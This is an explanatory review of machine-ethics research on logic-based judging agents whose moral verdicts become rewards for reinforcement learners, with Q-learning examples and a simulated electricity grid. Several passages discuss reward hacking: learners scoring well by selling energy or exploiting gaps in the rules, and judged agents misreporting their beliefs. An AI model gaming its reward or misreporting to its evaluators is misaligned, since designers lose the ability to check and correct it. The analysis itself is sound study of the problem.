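# Judging agents that score other agents' actions against moral values, and how their scores feed into learning

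## How a judge, a learner and the people around them fit together

A judging agent is a program that scores another program's actions against moral values and rules that people have written down. The other program learns from these scores. Research on such pairs belongs to machine ethics, which studies how machines behave toward people and other machines. Some judges apply logical rules, some weigh arguments for and against an action, and more recent ones are often language models. People can rewrite the judge's rules after watching how the learning program behaves under them.

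*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) defines an agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment, reacts to changes, pursues goals and interacts with others. In a multi-agent system, several agents share an environment, which raises moral questions that don't arise for a lone agent. *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of households using electricity. Even a single household raises the question of how much carbon its electricity use emits. When many households share a source too small for all of them, there is also the question of how to divide the electricity.

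### Learning from rewards

Most of the learning agents (learners, for short) use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The learner observes the current state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the learner receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its estimates, and the cycle repeats. The reward indicates only how satisfactory the chosen action was, not which action would have been correct. In this way the learner acquires a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy brings in the most reward over time.

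Reward over time is different from reward now. An action can pay well and still lead to a state in which every further action pays badly. Many algorithms therefore keep a Q-value for each pair of state and action, which is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state. Q-learning, the best-known of these algorithms, stores the estimates in a table and corrects one entry after every step. Chaput, in the thesis chapter *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, gives the correction in this form:

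Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward and s′ the next state. The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in s′, and is the learner's current estimate of the best it can do from there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

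In an invented example, a learner manages a household's electricity on an evening when the battery is nearly empty. Its table holds 4.00 for buying power from the national grid and 3.95 for cutting consumption, so it buys. A judge responsible for environmental sustainability scores the purchase at 0.2, and this score is the reward, the only moral input to the calculation. The best action in the next state has a Q-value of 3.0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.2 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.9, and the corrected entry is 0.9 × 4.00 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 3.89. Buying is now valued below cutting consumption, so the learner will cut consumption the next time it is in this state. If the judge had returned 1.0, the entry would have been 3.97 and the learner would have kept buying.

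The learner sometimes has to explore instead of taking the action with the highest estimate, because its estimates for actions it has hardly tried are unreliable. Other learners add two difficulties. Each learner's environment keeps shifting as the others change their policies, and a reward based on the state of the whole group is a poor measure of what any one agent contributed. Chaput points out that if every agent receives the group's reward, one that behaves badly among well-behaved agents still gets a high reward and has little reason to change. A common remedy is to estimate what the group's result would have been if that agent had not acted, and to reward the agent with the difference between the actual result and that estimate.

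### Values, rules and norms

A moral value is something people consider worth promoting or protecting, such as fairness or environmental sustainability. To decide whether a particular action is acceptable, the judge also needs moral rules, which state which actions support or defeat the value in a given situation. Chaput's thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* gives a rule under which buying up to 100 watts from the national grid supports environmental sustainability and buying more defeats it. A designer chose the figure of 100, and another designer with the same value could have chosen a different one.

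A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, possibly with exceptions. Alcaraz distinguishes legal norms such as traffic laws, social norms such as queuing, and ethical norms such as fairness in automated decisions. Norms need not be moral, and Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) observe in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that researchers who use norms to make an agent moral typically start by stipulating that those norms are moral.

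The difference between values and norms matters when a verdict has to become a number. Knoks and Slavkovik explain that philosophers separate evaluative terms (good, bad, better) from deontic ones (right, wrong, obligatory, forbidden). Goodness comes in degrees and leaves room for a neutral middle, while an action is either right or wrong. Rewards suit evaluative terms well because they also come in degrees. They suit prohibitions less well, because a violation is subtracted from a total and enough good done elsewhere can offset it. Chaput raises this objection against an earlier system by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, which adds a reward for praiseworthy acts to a penalty for breaking norms. Depending on the weights, an agent in that system could steal an object, give it as a present, and end up with a net positive reward.

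### The loop of designer, judge, learner and stakeholder

Designers can write such values and norms into a machine in advance, let it learn them from data, or combine the two. People can inspect written rules, and engineers can sometimes prove that an agent stays within them. But written rules do badly in situations that nobody foresaw, and they can contradict each other. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, recall Isaac Asimov's story of a robot that stood still, leaving its human colleagues in danger, because moving either way threatened to break one of its laws. Systems that learn from human behaviour or feedback adapt better and can pick up preferences that people find hard to formalise. But it is hard to establish what they have learned, and they inherit the faults of their data. For example, one system that Chaput discusses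 rewards an agent for resembling the average human, even though the average human sometimes drives too fast. Tennant and colleagues place these approaches on a continuum and found most of the work they surveyed near its two ends. In the hybrids between them, people state the principles and the machine learns how to act on them, as when a learner adapts to the verdicts of a judge that has written rules.

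Several later systems build on the version of this hybrid that Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*.

1. Designers create a shared environment, place learners in it to carry out some task, and write the judges' values and rules.
2. A learner perceives the state of the environment and acts.
3. Each judge receives the action together with data about the situation, applies its rules, and returns a verdict: moral, immoral or neutral.
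4. The system converts the verdicts into a reward, and the learner updates its Q-values.
5. The learner's actions meanwhile change the environment and so affect people. These stakeholders, among them users and regulators, influence the designers.
6. The designers, who have also been watching the learner, revise the rules where they dislike the behaviour.

The designers correct the learner indirectly by editing the rules. This changes the rewards, and the learner's behaviour should adapt after a period of relearning.

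Chaput and colleagues defend this indirect approach by arguing that it is hard to specify what an agent should do in every situation, especially when values conflict, and easier to look at a situation and point out what is unacceptable in it. That is plausible for people but less obviously true of a judge, which is a program and has to evaluate actions its designers may never have imagined. Revision can make up for this, so much depends on somebody noticing when the learner goes wrong. The model also links stakeholders to designers only by an arrow marked "influence", with no procedure for deciding whom to consult or how to settle disagreements. In the experiments, the researchers acted as the designers and consulted no stakeholders.

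### What differs from an ordinary reward function

In standard reinforcement learning, a function in the environment takes the current state, the action and the resulting state, and returns the reward as a number. Chaput moved this calculation from the environment to the judges. The learner still receives a single number after each action, and the Q-learning update is unchanged. Changing how the reward is calculated is not unusual. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews attempts to make reinforcement learning agents behave ethically and lists 22 papers that modified the reward function, compared with eight that modified the policy.

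The evaluation is now a separate component. Designers express it as values and rules instead of a formula, and they can decide separately what information it uses. A judge with data about every household can compare one household's consumption with the average and reach a more accurate verdict, but the residents lose some privacy.

Symbolic rules also give a learner coarser feedback than formulas can. Suppose a rule classes consumption as moral only if it is no more than 10% above the average. A learner that consumes 20% above the average gets a bad verdict. If it then tries 12%, it gets the same verdict and can't tell that it has improved. A formula based on the distance from the limit would give 12% a better score than 20%. Chaput considers this coarseness a disadvantage of the method and suggests logics that allow for degrees as a possible fix.

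### The reasons for a separate judge

The stated reasons for using a separate judge are that its rules are readable, it can be revised independently, and each value can have its own judge. These began as claims about the design, and the experiments are much more relevant to some than to others.

Readability has the least evidence behind it. Chaput and colleagues hope that judges can act as "accessible proxies" for people without technical training, who could read a rule about fairness more easily than a mathematical function and check it against their own principles. They give this as a motive but say that their experiments do not evaluate it. Mycin, an early medical expert system, gives some reason for doubt. It used similar rules and could list the ones it had applied, yet Chaput notes that doctors found it difficult to understand. Chaput expects graphs of arguments to be easier for lay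 readers but does not test this either. Even a perfectly readable judge would only show what the designers want the learner to do. To find out what the learner has learned, somebody has to watch it or examine its Q-values.

It is easier to test whether the judge can be revised independently of the learner. Chaput stresses in the introduction to the thesis that the values a society accepts, and its definitions of them, shift over time. A system that learned its ethics from a dataset would probably need a new dataset and fresh training each time. With a separate judge, designers can change the rules while the learner keeps running. They could also edit an ordinary reward function, so the advantage is convenience, and the more important question is whether the learner follows the new rules. The smart-grid experiments tested this by adding and removing judges partway through a run. Even good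 results there would not guarantee moral compliance, and the slides for the 2021 conference talk list the lack of such a guarantee among the method's limitations. A learner maximises reward, and it can earn a high reward in ways the designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

If each judge represents a single value, its set of rules stays short, and designers can add or remove a value by adding or removing one agent. Chaput and colleagues also argue that several points of view on the same behaviour produce richer feedback. Their first design loses some of this benefit because it averages the judges' scores before the learner receives anything. If one judge gives an action 1 and another gives it 0, the reward is 0.5. If neither judge finds anything of moral interest in the action, each returns the default score of 0.5, and the reward is again 0.5. The learner cannot tell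 a sharp conflict between two values from a situation in which neither was at stake. Chaput accepts that averaging settles a dilemma in advance and prevents the learner from recognising it.

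## The Ethicaa agents: judging another agent's conduct by logical rules

Chaput's judges are simplified versions of agents from Ethicaa, a French research project on ethics and autonomous agents. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes a procedure that such an agent uses to decide what it ought to do, and shows that the agent can use the same procedure to judge what another agent has done. These judgments are not used to train any agent. The designers wanted Ethicaa agents to evaluate others so that they could choose partners or punish offenders.

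### The good and the right

The model separates a theory of the good from a theory of the right. A theory of the good consists of moral values and moral rules, which classify actions as moral or immoral in a given context. A theory of the right consists of ethical principles and a ranking of them, and it identifies an acceptable action given what the agent wants and can do. Cointe and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. Stealing may be immoral according to a theory of the good, yet some philosophers accept it as right in this case.

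Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) add in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* that rightness also depends on the alternatives. If the orphan can get the apple honestly, stealing it is no longer right, although the moral rule about stealing hasn't changed. The agent needs a theory of the right because moral rules can contradict each other and it still has to act. The paper calls an action "moral" if it passes the theory of the good, and "rightful" or "ethical" if it passes the theory of the right.

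### From a situation to a verdict

The agents have a belief-desire-intention architecture, a common design in which a program stores statements about the world (beliefs) and goals (desires), and derives from them the actions it will carry out (intentions). The agents judge conduct through four processes, which Cointe and colleagues demonstrated with a program about Robin Hood. The program is written in Answer Set Programming, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and a solver works out what follows.

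The awareness process turns the state of the world into beliefs and desires. The Robin Hood program skips this step. Instead, the researchers typed in the beliefs directly, such as that Paul is poor and Prince John is rich. Robin desires to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich.

The evaluation process identifies which actions are possible and which are desirable. Each action has conditions and consequences. For instance, only an agent that is not poor can give, and a gift makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. An action is possible if the agent's beliefs satisfy its conditions, and desirable if the agent wants the action or one of its consequences.

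The goodness process applies the theory of the good, which has two kinds of entry. A value support links a value to an action in a context. The statement that giving to a poor agent supports generosity looks like this, where α stands for any agent:

⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩

A moral rule attaches a valuation, such as moral, amoral or immoral, to an action or a value in a context. "Killing a human is immoral" becomes:

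⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩

The underscore means the rule applies to the action whatever value it supports. Robin has a rule that generosity to the poor is moral, so giving to Paul counts as moral. Taxing Paul counts as immoral. The agent's desires and abilities make no difference at this stage, so saving the world counts as moral even for an agent that has no means of doing it.

The rightness process combines these classifications. Each ethical principle is a test that an action passes or fails, depending on whether it is possible, desirable and moral. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) explains Robin's six principles in words. The highest-ranked principle requires an action that is possible, desirable and moral, and no action passes. The second accepts a possible and moral action that Robin has no particular desire to do, and giving to Paul passes.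 The third accepts any possible and desirable action that is not immoral. Stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter (whom Robin believes to be rich) and courting Marian all pass. Robin gives to Paul because duty ranks above desire. If the designer swapped the second and third principles, the three actions that pass the third would tie for first place.

Ties matter because Cointe and colleagues define a dilemma as a choice in which an ethical principle can't indicate the best option. They illustrate this with a case based on Benjamin Constant's criticism of Kant. A fugitive is hiding in the house of an agent B. A killer arrives, asks where the fugitive is, and threatens to kill B for not cooperating. B has moral rules in favour of preventing murders and against lying, and wants no trouble with the killer. B tests three possible answers against three principles:

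| Action | At least one rule or desire favours it | No moral rule forbids it | It satisfies the doctrine of double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | pass | fail | pass |
| Lie | pass | fail | fail |
| Refuse to answer | pass | pass | pass |

The doctrine of double effect permits an action with a harmful side effect if, among other conditions, the agent does not intend the harm and has a sufficiently grave reason for allowing it. B ranks this doctrine highest. Telling the truth and refusing to answer both satisfy it, so the doctrine alone leaves B with a dilemma. B breaks the tie with the next principle in its ranking, which requires that no moral rule forbid the action. Only refusing to answer meets this requirement, so refusing is right by B's ranking.

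It is debatable whether telling a murderer where to find his victim satisfies the doctrine, and the program can't settle that because a person has to encode the doctrine first. Cointe and colleagues dropped the doctrine in their 2017 version of the example and reached the same answer with two simpler principles.

### Turning the process on another agent

An agent judges another by running the same processes and checking whether the observed action is among the moral actions and whether it is among the rightful ones. The verdict depends on whose beliefs, desires, rules and principles the judging agent uses.

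In a blind judgement, the judge knows only what the other agent did and relies on its own knowledge for everything else. In the Robin Hood program, Little John gives money to Peter. Robin believes Peter is rich, so he does not consider the gift rightful, and he judges Little John unethical.

In a partially informed judgement, the judge replaces part of its own knowledge with the other agent's. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Given these beliefs, Robin judged the same gift ethical. A judge might instead know the other agent's moral rules. It could then judge a physician by the code of medical ethics, even though that code doesn't apply to the judge itself. Or it might know the other agent's principles and their ranking, and check whether they lead to the same conclusions as its own.

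In a fully informed judgement, the judge uses the other agent's beliefs, desires, rules and principles throughout. This is useful for checking whether an agent follows the ethics it has publicly declared.

More information can therefore change which ethics a judge applies, as well as how accurate its verdict is. A blind judge checks whether an action fits the judge's own ethics, while a fully informed judge checks whether it fits the ethics of the agent that performed it. An agent with terrible values would pass the fully informed judge's test by acting on them consistently. Cointe and colleagues accept that every verdict is relative to the knowledge behind it. They leave open how a judge would obtain another agent's beliefs and rules, which an agent seeking a good verdict would have an incentive to misreport.

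The verdicts are also crude. In the Robin Hood program, an agent counts as unethical if it does anything Robin doesn't consider rightful, so a gift to the wrong person gets the same verdict as a theft from Paul would.

### Two judges and one purchase

Robin and Little John disagree about who is poor, which is a question of fact. Two judges who agree on the facts can still disagree because their values differ. Suppose an agent buys shares in EDF, a French energy producer that operates nuclear power plants. One judge values promoting renewable energy and the other values fighting climate change. Both use the single principle that an action is right if it is possible, desirable and not immoral.

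Both judges believe that EDF produces nuclear energy and that the buyer had enough money and wanted to profit from a rising price. Both therefore find the purchase possible and desirable. They differ in the goodness process. The renewable-energy judge has an entry stating that buying nuclear shares goes against its value, and a rule that such actions are immoral, so it finds the purchase wrong. The climate judge has an entry stating that buying them supports its value, and a rule that such actions are moral, so it finds the purchase right.

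Sharing beliefs wouldn't help the judges agree, because they already have the same ones. If they shared their moral rules and value supports, each could work out why the other reached its verdict, but neither would have a reason to change its own.

### Ethical traders on a simulated market

In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier gave both of these values to the same agent. They simulated a stock market in JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems. For their ethical agents, trading EDF was both moral and immoral. Trading Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment, was moral because the company had an environmental label.

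The 2017 article by Cointe and colleagues reports a larger version with four stocks. Fifty agents placed random orders to keep the market moving, ten speculated without ethics, and ten were ethical agents. The speculators normally bought when the short-term average price was above the longer-term average, and sold otherwise. The ethical agents used the same strategy to decide which trades were desirable, but judged those trades before making them. The researchers based these agents' values and rules on material that organisations had published online. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about €500.

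In ten runs of 30 minutes each, the ethical agents never traded EDF. Trading it was moral with regard to climate change but immoral with regard to renewable energy, and none of their principles allowed an action that was immoral in any respect. Just under half of their trades were in Legrand. The rest were in two companies not covered by their moral rules, which they traded for profit when no moral trade was available.

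The absence of EDF trades follows from the rules, so it mainly confirms that the program worked as intended. The Legrand result is a little more informative because it shows a moral preference shifting an agent's activity in a market where it also pursues profit. But Cointe and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much the ethics would cost with a realistic trading strategy, or how a population of ethical agents would affect a market. The agents also judged only their own trades, so the experiments didn't test the more distinctive half of the model, which is judging other agents.

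### From verdicts to trust

Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in a later report also titled *Ethics and autonomous agents*, had the traders judge each other. Whenever a buy order matched a sell order, the agents received a message and evaluated the parties to the trade. One verdict is a weak basis for choosing a partner, so each judge combines its verdicts on an agent into an image of that agent:

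image = total weight of the conforming actions ÷ total weight of all judged actions

The judge then converts this ratio into a label. In the experiment, a ratio below 0.4 was "improper", one from 0.4 up to 0.6 was "neutral", and anything higher was "congruent". If the label reaches the judge's threshold for trust, the judge records that it trusts the agent. A judge uses its whole ethics to form a single ethical image of each agent, but it can have several moral images of the same agent, for example one for honesty and one for the environment.

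The weights can change the judgment. Suppose a judge has seen ten trades by an agent, five of which conform to the judge's ethics. With equal weights the ratio is 0.5, which is neutral. If the last four trades all conform and the judge counts them double, the ratio becomes (1 + 4 × 2) ÷ (6 + 4 × 2) = 9/14, or about 0.64, and the image is congruent. The experiment used equal weights, but Boissier and colleagues suggest that heavier weights on recent actions could represent forgiveness. Tolerance could mean applying a low moral threshold until the judge has seen enough actions. Since judging and trusting are also actions, designers could write a rule that it is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness.

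Trust can also affect the judge's own decisions. For instance, designers can define the value of responsibility so that an agent supports it only if the agent delegates tasks to agents it trusts.

The researchers created three groups of ethical agents with different theories of the good and tracked one judge's images of the others. The images of agents that shared the judge's ethics stayed at similar values, and most other images slowly converged to a value that reflected the agent's behaviour. The images of random traders that had to keep trading a particular stock stayed at 0 or 1, because the judge's rules made every trade in that stock wrong or every trade acceptable. A program that places random orders can therefore get a perfect image because of the stock its designers assigned it. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the judge doesn't reason about intentions.

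An image also can't show whether a judge disapproves of an agent because of different beliefs, moral rules or principles. Approval can be misleading too. In another Robin Hood example from the report, Little John considers it immoral to steal from the poor, while Friar Tuck considers all stealing immoral. If Little John observes only that Friar Tuck follows Little John's rule, he can't tell that Friar Tuck's own rule is stricter. He might consider Friar Tuck a suitable partner until Friar Tuck condemns him for robbing someone rich.

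The report describes how the images developed but gives no results on whether using them improved cooperation among agents. It is plausible that this kind of trust improves cooperation, but so far it is only a proposal.

### Hand-written knowledge and no learning

People have to write all the moral knowledge the judge uses: the values, the actions that support them, the moral rules, the principles and their ranking. Cointe and colleagues expect the separation into parts to make the agents easier for people who are not AI specialists to configure, but they did not test this. The model covers only immediate actions and has no degrees of desirability or rightfulness. The experiments left out uncertainty about consequences. The researchers deliberately excluded simulated emotions so that people can check afterwards how a decision follows from the stated rules.

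A judge adds its verdict to its beliefs and may then refuse to cooperate with the judged agent, but that agent has no mechanism for learning from the verdict and changing its conduct. In the slides *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l'éthique*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) propose, as future work, defining shame and giving it a role in the agents' decisions. Chaput's simplified judges instead turn their verdicts into rewards, as described in *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*.

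## Logic-based judges in a simulated electricity grid

To test whether judges of this kind could train a learner, Chaput and colleagues simulated a neighbourhood that shares electricity. A chapter of Chaput's thesis, *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, describes the simulator. A local source, such as a hydroelectric plant, supplies a small grid. Each building has solar panels, a battery and a learner, which decides for the residents how much energy to use and trade. The buildings can also trade with the national grid.

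| Building | Limit on each quantity per step | Battery | Number in small grid | Number in medium grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 2,500 Wh | 500 Wh | 20 | 80 |
| Office | 14,100 Wh | 2,500 Wh | 5 | 19 |
| School | 205,000 Wh | 10,000 Wh | 1 | 1 |

Each step of the simulation represents an hour. The learner sets six quantities at once: how much energy to consume from the local grid, consume from the battery, store in the battery, give to the local grid, buy from the national grid and sell to the national grid. It bases this choice on eleven numbers, three of which are private to its building. These are the building's battery level, comfort, and gains or losses from trading. All the learners receive the other eight, which include the hour, the energy available and a measure of how equal the buildings' comfort is.

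A building's comfort depends on how much of its electricity need is met. The needs are taken from public data on buildings in Anchorage, Alaska. In an example from the 2023 article by Chaput and colleagues, a household and a school each consume about 80% of what they need. The household's comfort is 0.99 and the school's is 0.89, because the school has a stricter comfort curve.

Each of the four judges scores actions against one value. The security of supply judge favours actions that improve the residents' comfort, and the affordability judge marks down actions that cost them too much. The inclusiveness judge favours actions that make comfort more equal across the buildings, and the environmental sustainability judge favours actions that avoid trade with the national grid.

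The researchers kept energy scarce at most steps, so these values often conflict. A household that covers its full need leaves less for its neighbours. If it cuts back, its own residents lose comfort. It can make up the shortfall from the national grid, but that counts against sustainability and possibly affordability. At a few steps there is more energy than the buildings need, so learners can save some for later. The judges score only the current step, but a learner can still discover the benefit of saving because its Q-values include future rewards.

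### How a judge scores an action

Chaput calls the model LAJIMA, short for Logic-based Agents for JudgIng Morally-embedded Actions. Its judges keep only the goodness process of the Ethicaa agents. They don't check whether an action was possible, since the learner has already performed it.

A judge receives the same observations as the learner, plus the learner's action, and turns these numbers into beliefs. In an example from *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a battery reading of 0.27 becomes the belief storage(0.27). Learners express each quantity in an action as a fraction of the building's limit, so the judge converts it back into energy. If a household sets its consumption from the local grid to 0.78, the judge multiplies this by the household's limit of 2,500 and gets consumegrid(1950).

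The judge then evaluates the six parts of the action separately. The sustainability judge's 100-watt limit on buying energy looks like this as a rule, where ":-" means "if":

`valueSupport(buy_energy(X), "promote_grid_autonomy") :- X <= 100.`

Grid autonomy is part of environmental sustainability. A second rule makes any purchase above 100 watts (100 watt-hours over an hour) defeat the same value. The judge labels each part of an action immoral if it defeats the judge's value, moral if it only supports the value, and neutral if no rule applies.

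Each judge then computes a score:

score = number of moral parts ÷ (number of moral parts + number of immoral parts)

If all the parts are neutral, the score is 0.5. The learner's reward is the average of the judges' scores. Chaput illustrates this with two judges and a three-part action. The first judge labels the parts moral, neutral and neutral, so its score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1. The second labels them immoral, immoral and moral, so its score is 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 1/3. The reward is (1 + 1/3) ÷ 2 = 2/3.

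Neutral parts don't count in the formula, so a single moral part is enough for a perfect score if no part is immoral. The size of a quantity matters only if it crosses a limit in a rule. The appendix *Logic-based rules* lists the rules for all four judges, and a summary follows.

| Judge | Moral | Immoral |
|---|---|---|
| Security of supply | Consuming more than 100 Wh from the local grid or the battery, if comfort is at least 0.8 | Nothing |
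| Affordability | Selling more than 100 Wh | Buying more than 100 Wh when trading losses exceed the budget |
| Environmental sustainability | Buying or selling at most 100 Wh; giving any energy; consuming any energy from the local grid | Buying or selling more than 100 Wh; consuming more than 100 Wh from the local grid during heavy over-consumption, or from the battery when much energy is going to waste |
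| Inclusiveness, if equality is below 0.9 | Giving; buying or consuming from the local grid if the building's comfort is below 90% of the median | Selling; buying or consuming from the local grid if the building's comfort is above 120% of the median |

Over-consumption occurs when the buildings take more electricity than the local grid has. The local grid then automatically buys the difference from the national grid.

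In an invented example of how these rules combine, a comfortable household in a fairly equal neighbourhood consumes 600 Wh from the local grid, gives 10 Wh and buys nothing. There is no over-consumption. The household can also sell 200 Wh from its battery or sell nothing.

| Judge | Score if it sells 200 Wh | Score if it sells nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Security of supply | 1 | 1 |
| Affordability | 1 | 0.5 |
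| Inclusiveness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.75 | 1 |
| Reward | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Selling brings the higher immediate reward even though the sustainability judge labels it immoral. That label is one of four that the judge gives to parts of this action, so it lowers the judge's score by only a quarter. The affordability judge labels only the sale, which raises its score by half. Affordability outweighs sustainability here because its judge has rules about fewer parts of the action, not because the designers decided it should.

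### Learners for continuous quantities

An ordinary Q-table has one column for every possible action, which is impractical in this simulator because each action sets six quantities. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) point out in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* that even two quantities between 0 and 1,000 Wh, in steps of 1 Wh, would give a learner about a million combinations to try.

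The Q-SOM and Q-DSOM algorithms give each learner a short list of typical situations and another of typical actions. The learner keeps Q-values only for situation-action pairs drawn from these lists. Each list is a self-organising map, a small neural network whose points shift toward the data it receives. According to the thesis chapter *Learning behaviours*, the best settings were 144 typical situations and nine typical actions, so the Q-table has 1,296 entries.

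At each step the learner finds the typical situation closest to what it observes. It then picks one of the nine typical actions at random, favoring those with higher Q-values, and makes small random changes to the action's six quantities. If the altered action turns out better than the learner's estimate for the original, the learner moves the original toward the altered version.

Many learning algorithms explore less and update more slowly over time, so that they settle on a policy. Chaput and colleagues kept both rates constant because a learner that has settled can't easily respond to new rules. The drawback is that the learners never stop making random changes to their actions. Q-DSOM also uses a "dynamic" map, which can reorganise itself when the data change abruptly.

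Chaput first tested the learning algorithms, Q-SOM and Q-DSOM, without judges, using mathematical formulas as rewards. In one test, the formula changed twice during the run. With the small grid and average daily consumption, Q-SOM scored 0.89 and Q-DSOM 0.86, compared with 0.82 for DDPG and 0.72 for MADDPG, two established algorithms. These results were evidence that the learners could follow a changing reward.

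### Scores under different sets of judges

Chaput ran each scenario ten times with both algorithms. The scenarios differed in the size of the grid, in whether consumption followed a full year or an average day, and in which judges were active. There were seven arrangements of judges:

- In four of them, a single judge was active throughout, as a baseline.
- In the default arrangement, all four judges were active throughout.
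- In the incremental arrangement, the affordability judge started alone. Environmental sustainability joined at step 2,000, inclusiveness at step 4,000 and security of supply at step 6,000.
- In the decremental arrangement, all four started together. The same three judges left in the same order at the same steps, so that only affordability remained.

The learners scored nearly 1 when judged only on affordability or only on security of supply, and about 0.5 when judged only on inclusiveness. The two algorithms performed similarly except when sustainability was the only value. Chaput had tuned the algorithms' settings for the earlier formulas and didn't retune them for the judges, so better settings might have raised some scores.

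Grid size made no significant difference (p = 0.74). The 2023 article by Chaput and colleagues reports separate experiments, which used only the Q-DSOM algorithm and ran each scenario 20 times for 10,000 steps. They also showed no significant difference (p = 0.83). Both works present these results as a sign that the approach scales. The results are encouraging, but the absence of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two sizes perform equally, and the larger grid had only 100 learners. Chaput had found that, with formulas as rewards, learning seemed to get harder as the number of learners grew. The judges' coarser scores may hide a similar effect.

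When all four judges were active from the start, the average reward rose for most of the run and fell near the end, largely because of inclusiveness. Chaput and colleagues couldn't tell whether the learning algorithm or the rules caused the difficulty with inclusiveness, but they noted that it had the most rules. The school's rewards varied more than those of the households and offices, which the researchers attributed to the much larger quantities of energy the school can move.

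### What a high score means

Chaput defines a run's score as the average reward of all the learners at the end of the simulation. The judges therefore supply both the training signal and the measure of success. A high score is evidence that the learners complied with the rules, but not that the rules capture the values, because a mistake in a rule would affect the reward and the score in the same way.

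The printed rules suggest that this is a practical problem. Affordability is supposed to discourage residents' learners from spending too much, but its judge labels only one action moral, which is selling more than 100 Wh. A household that never trades spends nothing, yet it scores 0.5. To average nearly 1, the learners must have sold more than 100 Wh at almost every step. They learned to earn money from the national grid, which is a different aim from keeping electricity affordable.

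None of the four judges has a rule about storing energy. A learner could therefore fill its battery from the shared supply, sell that energy to the national grid and still get the top score for affordability. The published results for LAJIMA are rewards, so they don't show whether any learner did this.

The security-of-supply judge never labels anything immoral, so its score can't fall below 0.5. A household with no electricity would get 0.5, the same as the learners' average for inclusiveness. It is therefore misleading to compare scores for different values as if they were on one scale.

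Chaput reads the inclusiveness score of 0.5 as a sign that this value is harder to learn. The rules in *Logic-based rules* could also explain the score. Six of the ten apply only if the equality measure is below 0.9. The other four apply only if at least half the buildings have less than half the median comfort, which can almost never happen because no more than half can be below the median. So in a fair neighbourhood, every part of every action is neutral and every learner scores 0.5.

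In an unequal neighbourhood, the score depends on how comfortable the building is. The rules about selling and giving have no minimum quantity, so as printed they apply even to a building that sells and gives nothing. One of these parts is immoral and the other is moral. The rules about buying and consuming from the local grid have no minimum either. Counting the labels gives these scores:

| Situation | Inclusiveness score |
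|---|---|
| Equality at least 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Equality below 0.9, building's comfort above 120% of the median | 0.25 |
| Equality below 0.9, building's comfort from 90% to 120% of the median | 0.5 |
| Equality below 0.9, building's comfort below 90% of the median | 0.75 |

If the program matched the printed rules, an average near 0.5 is about what we would expect, whatever the learners had learned. A learner could influence its score only through its effect on comfort and equality. It could score highest by being worse off than its neighbours in an unequal grid, and it would lose reward if the inequality disappeared. The late fall in the inclusiveness reward therefore doesn't establish that the neighbourhood became less fair.

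When Chaput used a formula that directly rewarded equal comfort, Q-SOM scored 1.00 and Q-DSOM 0.99 with average daily consumption. Equal comfort may be easy to achieve in this simulator, but these results make it less likely that the learners were incapable of it.

The simulator already calculates comfort, equality, over-consumption and the share of trades that avoid the national grid. These measures could have provided a check on the judges that didn't depend on their own verdicts. Reporting them for each set of judges would show whether the neighbourhood improved, and a comparison with learners that act at random would show how much of each score came from learning. These checks would not settle whether the values are the right ones, but they could expose rules that fail to express them.

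In the thesis's final chapter, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, Chaput concedes that the LAJIMA results could have been better and that the rules were "perhaps too naive". That seems right, but the rules were enough to show that a learner can train on symbolic verdicts, which was the experiment's main purpose.

### Changing the judges while the learners run

The incremental and decremental arrangements test whether learners can adapt when designers add or remove values. The overall reward is a poor measure of this because it changes as soon as the set of judges changes. Suppose the household in the invented example sells 200 Wh at each step and only affordability counts, so its reward is 1. Adding the sustainability judge, with a score of 0.75, lowers the reward to 0.875 even though the household's behavior hasn't changed.

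Chaput and colleagues avoided this problem in the 2023 article by plotting each judge's score separately. The learners improved on sustainability even though they received only the combined reward, but they improved less than when sustainability was the only value. Adding the judges one at a time also seemed to soften the decline in inclusiveness, and gave slightly better results than the default arrangement. This is reasonable evidence that the learners respond to a new judge without starting over. The researchers considered removing judges less interesting and gave it less attention.

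But learners can respond to a new judge without doing what its designers want. At the start of an incremental run, the affordability judge rewards the learners for selling more than 100 Wh. From step 2,000, the sustainability judge labels the same sales immoral. In the invented example, selling now gives the household a reward of 0.875 and not selling gives it (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75, so the immediate reward still favours selling. A designer who had added the judge to stop these sales would see them continue, and would then have to change the affordability rule or how the system combines scores.

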